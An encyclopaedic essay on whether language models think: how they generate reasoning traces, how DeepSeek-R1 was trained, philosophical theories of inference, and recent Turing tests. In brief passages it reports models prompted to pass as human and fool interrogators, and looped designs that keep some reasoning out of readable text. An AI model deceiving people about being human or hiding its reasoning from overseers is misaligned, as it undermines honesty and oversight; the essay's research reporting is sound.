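# Whether language models think, and what comparing them with human thinking leaves unknown

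## How language models produce text that reads like thinking

A language model is a neural network trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text and used to generate text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Given a difficult sum, a recent model will often write out a page of working before it answers, which may include a line like "wait, let me check that". People disagree about what to make of that line. A critic calls it mimicry, because the training text contains many people checking their sums and the model produces words like theirs. One defender answers that humans also think by recombining what they have taken in, so the charge would apply to them too. Another defender objects that nobody has a settled account of what people do when they think, so neither side has a standard to compare with. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner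 (2026) describe a similar split among researchers, between those who credit the models with human-like capacities and those who see shallow pattern matching. This dispute is about whether models think, which is a different question from whether they are conscious.

Much of the argument over whether language models think depends on how they produce text that reads like thinking. Engineers can describe that procedure exactly, but it is much harder to work out what the trained network computes during it.

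### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the network outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

In an invented example, the text so far is "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, let me", and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "check" with probability 0.62, "redo" with 0.27 and "think" with 0.11. A program outside the network picks one, say "check", and adds it to the text. The network then processes the longer text and produces new probabilities, perhaps 0.70 for "that", 0.20 for "the" and 0.10 for "again". The program picks "that" and adds it, and the process repeats several hundred times to produce a page of working.

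The program may always take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. The random draw tends to work better for long reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that always taking the top token made the output more repetitive (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Because the draw is random, the same question can lead to different working on different runs. If the draw above had landed on "redo", the next set of probabilities would have been different, and perhaps all the later text too.

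The loop has no separate stage for planning the sentence. If planning happens, it happens inside the network while it computes the probabilities. The loop alone does not show whether a system that works by prediction could be thinking.

### Layers, attention and fixed weights

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, scores the relevance of each position in the text and those before it, then mixes information from them into that position's vector in proportion to the scores. The second, a small network, transforms each position's vector separately. In the example, attention at the last position could draw heavily on "17", "6" and "112", although other words stand in between. Each layer computes several sets of attention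 scores in parallel, and Millière and Buckner explain that each set can specialise in a different relation between words, such as that between a verb and its subject. After the final layer, the vector at the last position has taken in a good deal of context, and the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

The weights are the numbers that determine how all these scores and transformations come out. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed during an ordinary conversation. When a user corrects a model and the next reply is better, it is better because the text the network processes now includes the correction. The correction has no effect in a new conversation that doesn't include it.

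A model can pick up a pattern or instruction from the prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Given the lines 1→3, 2→5, 3→7 and then 4→?, it will very likely continue with 9. That answer doesn't show which pattern the model picked up, because "double the number and add one" and "add two to the previous answer" both give 9. Asking for 10→? next would distinguish the two rules, since the first gives 21 and the second gives 11. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes the field's emphasis as shifting from learning during training towards learning when someone queries the model.

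### What each kind of training contributes

Training comes in stages, and each stage makes the output resemble human thinking for a different reason.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes an enormous corpus and predicts the next token at each position. The lower the probability it gave to the actual next token, the larger the penalty, which is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the writer's next word was "check", a network that gave it a probability of 0.62 receives a penalty of 0.48, and one that gave it 0.11 receives a penalty of 2.21. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this across the corpus. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including prose in many languages, software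 code and mathematical data.

A corpus like that contains a great deal of written thinking, such as worked solutions, arguments, and forum posts in which someone notices their own mistake halfway through. To lower its penalty on such passages, the network has to give high probability to what people write after a false step. At this stage, the network's text resembles the written record of human thinking, which is selective because people leave most of their false starts out of what they publish.

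Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not much use for anything else. Post-training turns it into a product. Part of post-training is further imitation, using a curated set of prompts paired with good responses. In another part, people rank alternative responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. According to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic used both human and AI feedback to train that model. Training on ratings favours responses that look good to the rater, and a response presumably often looks good if it lays out its steps in a sensible order, in the voice of a careful person.

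The newest part of training is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program that has to pass tests, simple software can do the scoring. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason the method became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its answer.

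*DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure in unusual detail. DeepSeek took a base model and trained it, under the name R1-Zero, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A response earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its working between the required markers, and the content of the working earned nothing either way. The training algorithm then compared each response with the other 15:

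advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0 (leaving the marker reward aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If responses that include rechecking a line are right more often, training makes rechecking more common, and would do so even if no person had ever written that way.

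Over this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. Three people drew up a list of reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and DeepSeek counted five to seven times as many of them as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment". The increase may partly reflect longer responses, which have more room for every word. At about step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length, and the report notes a jump in both length and accuracy at that point. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the resulting models' traces, found that the pattern persisted, with "wait" and "alternatively" often marking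 the places where a model reconsiders what it has written.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway, which is the clearest sign that this reward did not favour human-like text. One reason the traces were not stranger is that the model began with habits from pretraining. Its prompt also described someone who first thinks and then answers, and the training objective included a small penalty for drifting away from a recent version of itself. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue more generally that training on human text, or on human approval, pulls a trace towards ordinary language, while reasoning training pulls it towards whatever helps to solve the problem. They judge that pretraining still has the stronger influence, but that this may change if developers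 scale up reasoning training a great deal.

DeepSeek then deliberately made the traces more human. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained R1, the released model, on these traces before its reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek says it made the change because users find such traces more engaging. It also warns that the vivid style may win unwarranted trust, and that the style mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and should not count as a sign of human-like intelligence. A further reward for keeping to one language made the traces easier to read but slightly worsened coding results in a test on a smaller model. Phrases like "hmm, okay" are harder to take as evidence of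 thought when some of them are there because DeepSeek thought users would like them.

In practice, developers interleave these kinds of training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes four successive stages in R1's training: imitation of the rewritten examples, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, imitation of about 800,000 examples that included the model's own best outputs, and a final round of reinforcement learning that added preference ratings.

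Developers' documents from 2026 confirm the outline of this process but give few details of the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's current flagship, states that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to reason, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, and that they can produce a long chain of thought before responding. It does not say how the training scores a trace. Anthropic's summary lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning among the training text. These documents leave unclear whether either company handles the style of its traces as DeepSeek did in 2025.

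### Why writing the steps down helps

Models get more answers right when they write reasoning traces. Imitation does not explain this improvement, though it could explain why the traces look familiar. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, cite two odd findings from earlier work. Accuracy improves when a model is simply told to "think step by step", and also when it is given worked examples whose steps are wrong. They infer that the form of the steps matters at least as much as the content, and propose that writing steps lets the network do more computation in sequence.

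Suppose a language model is given five cups in a row and a list of two hundred swaps. To say where each cup ends up without writing anything first, it has to work out the answer in one pass through its layers, and the number of layers is the same however long the list is. Each layer can do a huge number of computations in parallel, but a step that depends on an earlier result has to wait for a later layer. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, never back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it out as a token, which then becomes part of the input to the next pass. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each pass has only one easy update to make.

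Li and colleagues proved this formally. Without written steps, the depth of the network limits how many operations it can do in sequence. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. They also trained transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder, which a network can do in parallel, needed little depth. The other three tasks included tracking repeated rearrangements, much like the cups. Without written steps, these three either needed a very deep network or even a very deep network failed. With written steps, a shallow network was enough. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the length of its trace can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, by keeping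 the machine's state and memory in the tokens.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a given model uses its trace in this way. Some of the results also rest on unproved, though widely believed, conjectures about what shallow circuits cannot do. In addition, a model can do a good deal of work in a single pass without any of it appearing in words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, that Google's Gemma 3 models can perform between one token and the next. For the largest model, with 27 billion weights, the limit was 11,662, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. Showing how far a trace reflects the process behind an answer therefore requires separate evidence.

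In a looped transformer, a newer design, a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats this as a way to add sequential steps without putting them into language. Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (September 2026) that OpenAI had used the technique in part of GPT-6 Astra, so that some of that model's step-by-step work produces no text. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more detail on the design.

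## What counts as thinking, and which definitions language models meet

Whether a model that writes "let me check that" is thinking depends partly on what "think" means, and the word covers several things. Suppose a woman wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night and puts on her boots. If the words "better wear boots" run through her mind, she has a conscious thought. She can also hold a belief without having a conscious thought, as she does when she is asleep and still believes that her office is on the third floor. If the rain reminds her of a holiday in Wales, one thought has led to another without supporting it. If she concludes from the rain that the streets are wet, she has made an inference, because the first thought supports the second. If she spends ten minutes working out whether to cycle, given the wet streets, the roadworks and a meeting at nine, she is deliberating.

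A language model could do some of these things and not others. Most of the philosophical argument is about inference, because deliberation consists largely of inferences, and a chain in which each thought merely brings the next to mind doesn't seem enough to count as working through a problem.

An inference also differs from a written argument. Boghossian (2018) describes an argument as a set of propositions, some of them premises and one the conclusion, and an inference as a movement of thought. A model can print a valid argument, but so can a photocopier, which makes no inferences. The dispute is about whether the model's text results from any movement of thought.

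### Whether thinking has to be conscious

The case for making consciousness a condition of thinking starts from the experience of following an argument. Chudnoff, in *Inferential Seemings*, points to a felt difference between following an argument and merely keeping up with it. A student may accept each line of a proof and still not see why the last line follows. When she does see it, her experience changes. If that experience is part of inferring, a system with no experience can at best keep up. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, also limits his subject to reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily, even when it is as quick as inferring from rain that the streets are wet.

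Some experiments suggest that people also infer without awareness. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions* cites one by Reverberi and colleagues in which participants saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for 50 milliseconds between masking images, too briefly for anyone to notice it consciously, and participants found q easier to process. When the experimenters flashed q instead, p did not become easier to process. This counts against simple priming, since both p and q had appeared in the first statement. The difference matches the logic, because "if p then q" and p together entail q, but "if p then q" and q don't entail p.

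The result counts against the claim that every inference requires a conscious experience of the conclusion following from the premises. But it involves only one very short inference, so it doesn't show that anyone could plan a journey or prove a theorem unconsciously. Chudnoff's observation is compatible with the result, because the feeling that a conclusion follows may usually accompany people's inferences without being what makes them inferences. Someone who defends the conscious-experience requirement can reply that the unconscious process isn't really inference, but then the disagreement is mostly about the word "inference".

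It also seems better, for a practical reason, to leave consciousness out of the definition of thinking. If it were included, nobody could say whether a model infers anything until they had settled whether it has experiences. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats beliefs and desires as states that can be understood in undemanding terms, and conscious experience as much more demanding to attribute. It also compares models with animals, since someone who says that a dog wants its dinner does not have to suppose that the dog's wanting is just like a person's. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) likewise set consciousness aside in *How LLMs Might Think*, where they assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious.

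### Whether models have beliefs to reason from

If inference is a movement between beliefs, a model without beliefs cannot infer. Millière and Buckner describe four conditions that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like state in a model. The state should track the truth and cohere with the model's other belief-like states. It should also be detectable by the same method across different subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

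Researchers look for such states with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal vectors. Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular probing methods and found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. A probe that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true has probably picked up something other than truth, such as whether a sentence is about a topic an encyclopaedia covers. This failure of the probes leaves open whether the models had beliefs that a better probe could find.

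Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. Even if they are right, a system might hold beliefs without being able to mean anything by words, as many animals presumably do.

Whether models have beliefs is an open question, so most of the arguments below are about what kind of step takes a model from one thought to the next, if it has thoughts at all.

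### Standards of inference, from strict to lenient

Philosophers disagree about what makes a step an inference, and a simple syllogism shows how much the choice of definition matters. All whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air. Suppose a person, a language model and an imaginary calculator each reach this conclusion. The calculator has keys for "all", "are" and the letters of the alphabet. When the user enters "all W are M" and "all M are A", it displays "all W are A".

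Boghossian's taking condition is the strictest standard. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies explains that under this condition, a thinker infers only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The condition is meant to exclude a mind that moves "blankly" from premises to conclusion, in the words of *Inference and Experience*, without grasping any relation between them. A person who sees why the syllogism works meets the condition, but someone who correctly says that whales breathe air because she remembers it from school does not. The calculator also fails, because it doesn't take the premises to support the conclusion. A language model could write "it therefore follows" whether or not it takes the premises to support the conclusion, and Millière and Buckner judge the case that models meet standards this demanding to be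 tenuous.

Several philosophers think the condition is wrong even for people. One long-standing worry is that it leads to a regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief, the thinker has to get from the premises and this extra belief to the conclusion, which looks like another inference that needs another such belief. Wright (2012) concludes that the condition should go. Smithies argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference, and that a theory of inference can do without it. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) replaces it with the test that a good theory of inference should explain why nobody can sensibly reason in ways like "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so".

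Shea (2024) looks for a middle position in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*. He agrees that when a person infers, they have some appreciation that the conclusion follows, but he thinks this appreciation is a feeling rather than a further belief. The feeling lets people monitor their own thinking without forming beliefs about it. The calculator has nothing like this. To infer in this sense, a model would need an internal signal that tracked whether its own steps followed from one another, and stating in its output that they did would not be enough.

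Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum drop the demand for conscious appreciation. Their basic unit is the bare inferential transition, a step from one mental state to another that meets three conditions:

- Both states have a sentence-like structure, with parts that combine in a definite way.
- The system has a built-in rule that applies to the two states because of that structure.
- No other factor intervenes to cause the step.

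The rule has to be logical, meaning that it applies regardless of what the states are about. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a system with a fixed routine that takes it from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". They would not count that as inference, because the routine works only for rain and streets. A system can have a built-in rule and still break it often, as long as it would follow the rule if nothing went wrong.

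By this standard, a person can infer that whales breathe air without noticing the inference. The calculator comes close, because its inputs are sentence-like and its rule works for any letters. It falls short because the standard applies to mental states, and the calculator's "W" is not a thought about whales or anything else. For a language model, the standard applies to the internal states that produce its sentence-like text, not to the text itself. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies suggesting that transformers lack the necessary structure, while Millière and Buckner cite more recent studies in which transformers trained on formal tasks learned rule-like computation.

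A looser test is whether a system performs non-content-specific computation, which Shea distinguishes from content-specific computation in another distinction that Millière and Buckner explain. A non-content-specific computation applies the same procedure whatever the contents are, and it need not use sentence-like states. A content-specific computation is valid only for particular contents, as when a model has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". The calculator passes easily. The whale example is a poor test for the person and the model, because both have seen the conclusion before. "All dorps are mips, and all mips are blue" is a better one. A person can see that all dorps are blue, and a current model will very likely say so too. The model may have learned the pattern from thousands of similar puzzles, but a pattern that works for any nouns meets this standard. The model's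 internal process may be messier, since Millière and Buckner mention evidence of a general circuit for syllogisms that stored knowledge about the world can override.

Buckner's own standard, from a 2019 paper, is the most lenient. His example, as Gottlieb and colleagues retell it, is a group of lions that hunt giraffes. Lions rarely do this because a giraffe can kick, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot. When a lioness sees a giraffe in such a place, she judges that the situation is like the earlier ones and attacks. She doesn't need sentences or a rule of logic to do this. Buckner counts her judgement as inference because she uses experience to interpret an ambiguous sight flexibly, treating a giraffe as deadly or as prey depending on the setting.

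In the same way, a person could reach the conclusion about whales by noticing how much they resemble other mammals she knows. The calculator did well on formal rules but fails here because it has learned nothing and cannot judge one case to be like another. Language models do better. According to Millière and Buckner, a model would meet this standard if the changes in its internal vectors were guided by procedures that generalise and not just by memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. "Strict" and "lenient" therefore describe the order of the definitions only roughly, because a device can follow a logical rule perfectly and still lack the flexibility that makes the lioness a plausible thinker.

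### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that language models do not think at all. Their argument has two premises:

1. If a language model thinks, it is rational.
2. If a language model thinks, it is not rational.

If a model thought, it would therefore be both rational and not rational, which is impossible, so it does not think. On the modest definition of "rational" that Gottlieb and colleagues report, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail or confirm its conclusion.

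Stoljar and Zhang argue that a thinking model would not be rational, because its premises would always be about words. Treating a fact about a word as a fact about the thing it names is a use-mention fallacy, like concluding that Paris is small because "Paris" has five letters. If a model writes that the streets are wet, then on their view the belief behind this could only be something like "the token 'wet' very often comes after 'it rained, so the streets are'". That is a fact about English, and it neither entails nor confirms anything about the streets.

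In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) hold a similar view. They say that when someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, it gives the most likely continuation of a sentence, based on the statistics of its training text, and does not reason about the Moon landing. They conclude that models generate plausible explanations from learned associations but do not test them against reality.

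It is unclear whether this is enough to support Stoljar and Zhang's conclusion. Millière and Buckner warn against the redescription fallacy, concluding that a system lacks an ability because its workings can be described more simply. Training penalised the network for giving low probability to the next token, but that does not settle what the trained network's internal states are about. Millière and Buckner also describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training matters. When human raters prefer factually accurate answers, training favours internal states that help produce them, and those states may thereby acquire the function of carrying information about the world.

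Even a belief about words could support a conclusion about the world, so reasoning from word statistics to facts is not always a fallacy. People reasonably draw conclusions about the weather from a thermometer reading, which is a fact about a column of liquid. Similarly, people write that Neil Armstrong was first on the Moon largely because he was, so the frequency of that sentence is some evidence that it is true. To make this inference, a thinker would also need a belief connecting what people write with how things are, and whether a model has one is an open question.

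According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang also concede that a model's conclusions, like its premises, might be about tokens. Its inferences would then be correct, though only as inferences about tokens. Stoljar and Zhang don't think this helps the model's case much, but it seems to seriously weaken their argument, because such a model would be rational by their own definition and the second premise would be false. They could still say that the model does not think about the world, which is a weaker conclusion than that it does not think.

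Language models may also fail to be rational in a stricter sense. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will give incoherent probabilities, so someone could offer it a set of bets on which it was sure to lose overall. He argues that it will also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If he is right, this limits how good an agent a language model could be. But it does not support Stoljar and Zhang's argument, because a thinker can fall short of the ideal and still make mostly correct inferences, and people's probabilities are often incoherent too.

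Stoljar and Zhang use an extreme example to support the first premise, that a thinking model would be rational. They imagine a supposed thinker who never responds correctly to evidence, so that no belief it starts from ever supports a belief it reaches. They say it would be better to conclude that it is not a thinker than that it is a hopelessly irrational one. They intend the premise to hold only by and large, which allows for ordinary human error. Still, someone whose inferences were correct a third of the time would not be rational by the definition, but would obviously be thinking. Redefining "rational" as "correct at least sometimes" would avoid this problem, but the second premise would then have to be that a model's inferences would never be correct.

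Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue that being irrational, in the relevant sense, means making incorrect inferences, and that making inferences, even incorrect ones, is a way of thinking. An irrational model would therefore be thinking. They point out that when a mathematics teacher marks a bad step in a pupil's work, the teacher doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

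Very different theories of inference agree that a mistaken inference is still an inference. On Boghossian's account, inferring involves taking a premise to support a conclusion, and a person can do that wrongly. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, inference follows a built-in rule, which could be a bad one, such as the rule that goes from "if p then q" and q to p. On Buckner's, a lioness could infer that a hunt was safe and still get kicked in the head, because a storm had left the sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe.

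All of this is convincing about bad inferences, but Stoljar and Zhang's example doesn't challenge I2, the step from "incorrect inference" to "inference". They ask what reason anyone would have to call a system's steps inferences if the steps were never correct. Philosophers known as interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs only if treating it as a rational believer is the best way to explain its behaviour, so for them a thinker who is always wrong would make no sense. But on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, a system that always applied a bad logical rule would be inferring every time. Whether the first premise is true therefore depends on which theory of what thoughts are is correct, and the example doesn't decide between them.

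### Whether models think only by association

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the argument that models do not think, and propose that if models think, they probably do so only by association. In this kind of thinking, one mental state calls up another through a learned link, not because the first supports the second. They do not take this to mean that models have no minds. People readily call it thinking when the word "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers.

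They distinguish association from inference by what can change a transition. Someone who got sick after eating a fish dish may feel ill at the smell of it for years, even after learning that the cook had poisoned that one dish and the fish itself was harmless. Extinction and counterconditioning can weaken an association like this. In extinction, one half of the pair repeatedly appears without the other, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell that has rung many times without food. In counterconditioning, the link acquires a new, opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Reasons can change an inference. In an example from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a person who discovers that bananas are really red, and that she was the victim of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that a banana must be yellow.

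Gottlieb and colleagues therefore propose that a transition is probably associative if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it and rational influence cannot. They then go through four ways of changing what a language model does.

Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a linguist's famous example of a sentence that is grammatical but meaningless. Prompted with "sleep", the model produces "furiously". Its developers then continue pretraining it on the whole of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, and it gradually starts producing "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction, because "sleep" has repeatedly appeared without "furiously".

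A pretrained model might sometimes tell users "that's a stupid question", as people on internet forums do. Human raters give such replies low scores, and fine-tuning makes them rarer. Gottlieb and colleagues count this as counterconditioning because the low score gives a negative value to a link the model already had. By "value" they mean only something that encourages or discourages behaviour, and they do not assume that the model feels anything.

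Raising a language model's temperature setting makes it more likely to choose less probable tokens, so a model that always answered "France" when asked where Paris is may give more varied replies. Gottlieb and colleagues say that this does not act on any particular transition. They compare it to electrodes that make someone think of food whenever she tries to solve an equation. The electrodes would disturb inferences and associations alike, so the disturbance would not show which she had been making.

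In a chat, a user can give a model a reason, and the model often changes its answer. Gottlieb and colleagues recognise this as the hardest case for their view. They grant that in-context learning looks like real learning and not much like association, especially if the model is applying a rule such as "double the number and add one".

Pretraining and fine-tuning give less support than they seem to for the view that language models have purely associative minds. In extinction, an association weakens because one thing repeatedly appears without the other, but those appearances are also evidence that the two don't always go together. A person who saw a hundred red bananas would have good reason to stop expecting yellow ones, and an observer who saw only the bananas and the change in her expectations could not tell whether she had lost an association or revised an inference. How a system was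 trained also doesn't determine what it learned. A child drilled in long division with sweets for right answers would still end up following a rule. By Gottlieb and colleagues' own test, she would show this by correcting a mistake once someone explained it to her. The case for purely associative minds therefore depends almost entirely on evidence from conversation.

Buckner's view of the lioness raises a further difficulty. He treats inference as a refined form of association, with no sharp line between them. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the line may not be perfectly sharp, but if Buckner is right, a model could work entirely by association and still make inferences.

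### Whether an argument in a chat can be a reason for a model

Suppose a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, and a user replies that Baltimore is not in Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the user has given a good reason to change the answer, but they deny that the model can change it for that reason. A person may have a good reason to eat vegetables, such as her health, but eat them only to please her parents. They argue that a thinker has to believe something to act on it as a reason. This holds, they say, whether reasons are beliefs, propositions or facts, since even a fact can affect what a thinker does only through some state like belief. They place a model's beliefs, if it has any, in its weights, which do not change during a conversation. They conclude that nothing the user types can become a belief of the model's, and so no argument in a chat can influence it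 rationally.

The weak step is the claim that the beliefs must be in the weights. This is plausible for standing beliefs, such as the woman's belief about her office while she slept. But Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count judgements made at a particular moment as thoughts, along with standing beliefs. When a model processes the user's correction, its weights stay fixed, but the vectors it computes change and affect what it writes next. Those vectors are the natural place to look for a momentary judgement, and the argument contains no reason to rule them out.

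The same requirement would have strange results for people. Neuroscientists generally connect long-term memory with lasting changes in the links between neurons, which are the nearest thing in a brain to a model's weights. Working memory holds a few items for some seconds while a person uses them. On a long-standing account, it depends mainly on continuing activity in neurons, although some researchers think that brief changes in the links also play a part. A man with severe amnesia might hear from a friend that the café is closed on Mondays and that today is Monday, suggest going somewhere else, and forget the exchange ten minutes later. If only a lasting change could make something his reason, he changed the plan for no reason, which is very hard to accept.

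Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that the man had a short-lived belief. That seems right, but they would then have to give up the claim that a belief needs long-term storage, and it would be unclear why a model's short-lived states could not be beliefs too. They would have to find another difference between a person's working memory and a model's processing of the conversation. One candidate is that people can usually move what they hold in working memory into long-term memory, while an ordinary model cannot. But whether the man later remembers the conversation seems irrelevant to whether he responded to a reason during it.

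A better defence is that the correction leaves the old link in place. The model may say "Baltimore" again in a new conversation, which suggests that the user only added to the input and never changed the transition itself. This is a fair point, and Gottlieb and colleagues do say it is a bit forced to speak of changing a model by chatting with it at all. But the comparison with the fish dish then weakens their argument. The information about the poison does not relieve the nausea even while the person is thinking about it. A correction often does change what a model says for the rest of the conversation, which is closer to what happens with the bananas.

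They also consider whether a user might rationally influence a model by directing its attention, without giving it a new belief. Following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, they hold that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when a recruiter who has inferred something from a prejudice looks only at certain parts of a CV. We would have to know whether a model makes inferences before we could tell whether its attention is of that kind. This shows at most that chatting with a model gives no evidence either way. But their argument relies on the premise that rational influence does not change a model's transitions. If nobody can tell whether chatting is rational influence, that premise is unsupported, and it does not follow that models probably think only by association.

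Gottlieb and colleagues posted their preprint in April 2026, so there has been little time for replies in print. Even if the objections above hold, they don't show that models infer. A correction could still work by association, if the words "not in Texas" made "Baltimore" less likely to come next. Researchers could test this by giving a model good arguments and bad ones that use much the same words and sound equally confident. If the model gave up correct answers as readily for the bad arguments as for the good ones, that would be evidence for association. If it changed its answers mainly for the good ones, across subjects that were new to it in that form, it would be hard to deny that the reasons made the difference.

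## The difference between imitating thought and thinking

Testing a model with good and bad arguments means judging it by its replies. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines this way in 1950, and critics have objected ever since that a machine could give all the right replies without thinking.

### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaces it with a game. Answering the question would require defining "machine" and "think", and if the definitions followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which Turing thought absurd. In the game, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether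 the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reads Turing's imitation game as a description of how people might come to judge a machine intelligent, not as a test of what intelligence is. He agrees with Turing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a machine to have it. That may be right for social questions, such as what happens when people trust a chatbot's advice. But someone who asks whether a model makes inferences wants to know whether people are correct when they take it for a thinker.

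Turing also answered an objection about consciousness from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, you could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. He noted that people instead politely assume that everyone thinks. Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and suggested that a machine able to defend the wording of its sonnet under questioning would satisfy most doubters.

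This argument works well against a demand for certainty but less well against a more modest doubt, because people have more than conversation to go on when they credit each other with thought. They also know that other people have the same kind of brain and learned to talk in much the same way. Neither is true of a machine, so more of the evidence that it thinks has to come from its conversation.

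### What recent Turing tests measured

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-player game with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, and after five minutes chose which one was the person. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine about half the time. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a repeat with 15-minute games, which used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

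| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. The persona prompt told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 did much worse without the persona, when the prompt only told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information.

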